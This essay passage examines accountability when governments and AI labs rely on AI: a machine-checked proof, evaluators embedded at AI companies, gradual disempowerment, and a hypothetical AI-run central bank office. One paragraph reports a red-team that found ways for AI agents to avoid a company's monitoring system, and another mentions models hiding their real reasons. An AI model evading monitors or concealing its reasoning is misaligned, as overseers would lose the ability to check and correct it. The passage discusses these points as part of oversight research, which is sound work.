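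Mathematics has an example of a machine certifying an argument that few people could read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

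The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. People could accept the result without reading the whole proof or following its argument, as long as they made sure that the opening statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis and that the checking software was sound. A shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared within five days, and Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

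This shows that people can sometimes trust an argument that no one understands. But the method works because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis says and which steps a proof may use. There is no such agreement on what would prove that Bank Rate should be 4%. Economists disagree about how wages respond to interest rates, and voters disagree about how many job losses to accept in exchange for lower inflation.

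A computer could still check part of a policy argument. For the hypothetical rule on factory filters, it could prove that the net benefit of $120 million follows from the agency's assumptions, but not that the filters would prevent 40 deaths or that $13 million was the right value for each death prevented. Expert readers would then not have to check the arithmetic and could spend more time on the assumptions, where most of the disagreement lies.

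Even in mathematics, people may want more from an argument than certification that it is correct. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, wrote that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding. A legislature has a more practical reason to want understanding, because it may need to change the policy next year and could not learn how from a certificate that the old decision was correct.

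### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In late 2026 two leading AI companies began letting outside experts examine their work from the inside. Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI (2026) then announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations publish independently within agreed scopes, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

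These evaluators meet some of the conditions for understanding by proxy better than most readers of central bank publications do. They know the technology, and they can see things that no journalist or member of parliament could. Because several organisations are inside OpenAI, one may notice what another has missed.

An earlier exercise suggests that such access can be useful. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

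But OpenAI chose to make that change. A bank examiner works for a public authority that can order a bank to act, while the evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they assess, and their main power is to publish what they find. Evaluators who want to keep their access also have a reason to avoid annoying the company, much as an economist who needs a central bank's data might soften her criticism. A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

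The evaluators also read for a different purpose. They might discover that a model hides its real reasons, which any public body using it would need to know. But they would not normally find out whether an agency had ignored the best objection to its rule, or whether its choice of ozone limit was sensible, so a government that relied on AI would still need people to read its own decisions.

### Correcting a body that cannot work without AI

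Published reasons are of little use if nobody can act on them, and dependence on AI could weaken the ability to do so even if the law stayed the same. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, any government might become less responsive for the same reason.

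On this account, democratic procedures could survive but mean little. Politicians would still vote, but they would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law was. Officials can answer questions about their decisions, whereas AI decisions might be too complex for people to review without "yet more AI-driven cognition". Monitoring of AI already relies partly on other AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for developers to use one advanced AI agent to watch another.

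Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight, standards for making AI output understandable, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries will be tempted to get around any limits that make them less competitive. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

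Critics dispute this forecast about whole societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable because a society with failing institutions might struggle to keep improving its technology, and people losing income and influence might vote for restrictions while their votes still counted.

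A government could lose control of a single institution long before anything so dramatic happened. Australia's treasurer can legally overrule the central bank, but he needs someone to tell him what rate to choose instead. If the bank and the treasury both relied on the same AI system and had let most of their economists go, he would have few alternatives beyond the system's other suggestions. Parliament could dismiss the governor, but her successor would still have the same system and too few economists.

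Ministers already depend on central bank staff they could not easily replace. But economists can move to the treasury, advise the opposition or criticise their old employer after they retire, so their knowledge is not confined to the bank. AI might make governments more independent in some ways, since they could switch to a rival supplier far faster than they could train a new generation of economists. They would still need people who could tell whether the rival's AI was better.

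### An AI-run Rate Office

A hypothetical country gives control of interest rates to a new Rate Office. Parliament sets an inflation target of 2%. Eight times a year an AI system sets the rate and publishes its reasons, and a director and two deputies have 24 hours to block the decision. In March the system sets the rate at 4%. In May the supplier installs a new version, and in June the system raises the rate to 4.75%, attributing the increase to wages in its published reasons.

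MPs ask whether the economy has changed or the system has. If the office has kept the old version, it can run it on June's data. The old version chooses 4.25%, so the change in the economy added a quarter of a point to the rate and the supplier's update added half a point. Borrowers are therefore paying more mostly because of an update that nobody outside the office knew affected policy. If the office has deleted the old version, MPs have only the explanation about wages.

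The table sets out how existing duties would fare at the Rate Office:

| Existing duty | What would still work | What would fail | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and votes | A record of why officials did or did not block a decision | Votes by copies of one system, which share the same flaws | Saved versions, data and instructions, so outsiders can rerun decisions |
| Forward guidance | A list of the rates the system would set in many scenarios | Guidance from a version the office has replaced | A published comparison of old and new versions before each update |
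| Notice and comment | Full answers to objections | Useful comment on decisions that take effect within a day | A comment period for major changes to the system |
| Impact statements | Comparison of many more options | Any claim that the system can settle how much jobs matter | Priorities that Parliament sets and reviews |
| Letters and hearings | The director's answers to MPs | A letter that the system writes and she only signs | Questions that she has to answer without its help |
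| Dismissal and override | Power over the officials and the supplier | Fear of dismissal as an influence on the system | Staff who can set a rate without AI |

Forward guidance could be far more precise than a human committee's. The office could publish the rate that its system would set at each of 100 combinations of inflation and unemployment, and anyone could check later decisions against the list. But if traders could predict the system perfectly, market prices would mostly reflect the system's own assessments, which is what Warsh dislikes about guidance. Companies might also distort their survey answers if they knew how much weight the system gave the survey. The office could publish the list but show the more sensitive details only to a parliamentary committee.

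Parliament would have more work to do. Members of a human committee can leave their differing views about jobs and inflation partly vague, and settle each case by argument and compromise. An AI system will also strike some balance between jobs and inflation, and if Parliament does not choose that balance, it will come from the supplier's training or the office's instructions. MPs could choose it without writing equations. The office could show them the jobs lost and months of high inflation that each of three settings would have produced in past recessions, and they could debate which they preferred.

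The director's ability to say no to the system would be the hardest thing to preserve. To help preserve it, she and a small staff could choose a rate twice a year before seeing the system's choice, then publish both rates and explain the difference. This would cost money, and if the system was better, their rate would often be the worse one. But if she had not blocked any decision in ten years, MPs could use those 20 independent rates to judge whether she had good reason to agree with the system or had lost the ability to disagree.
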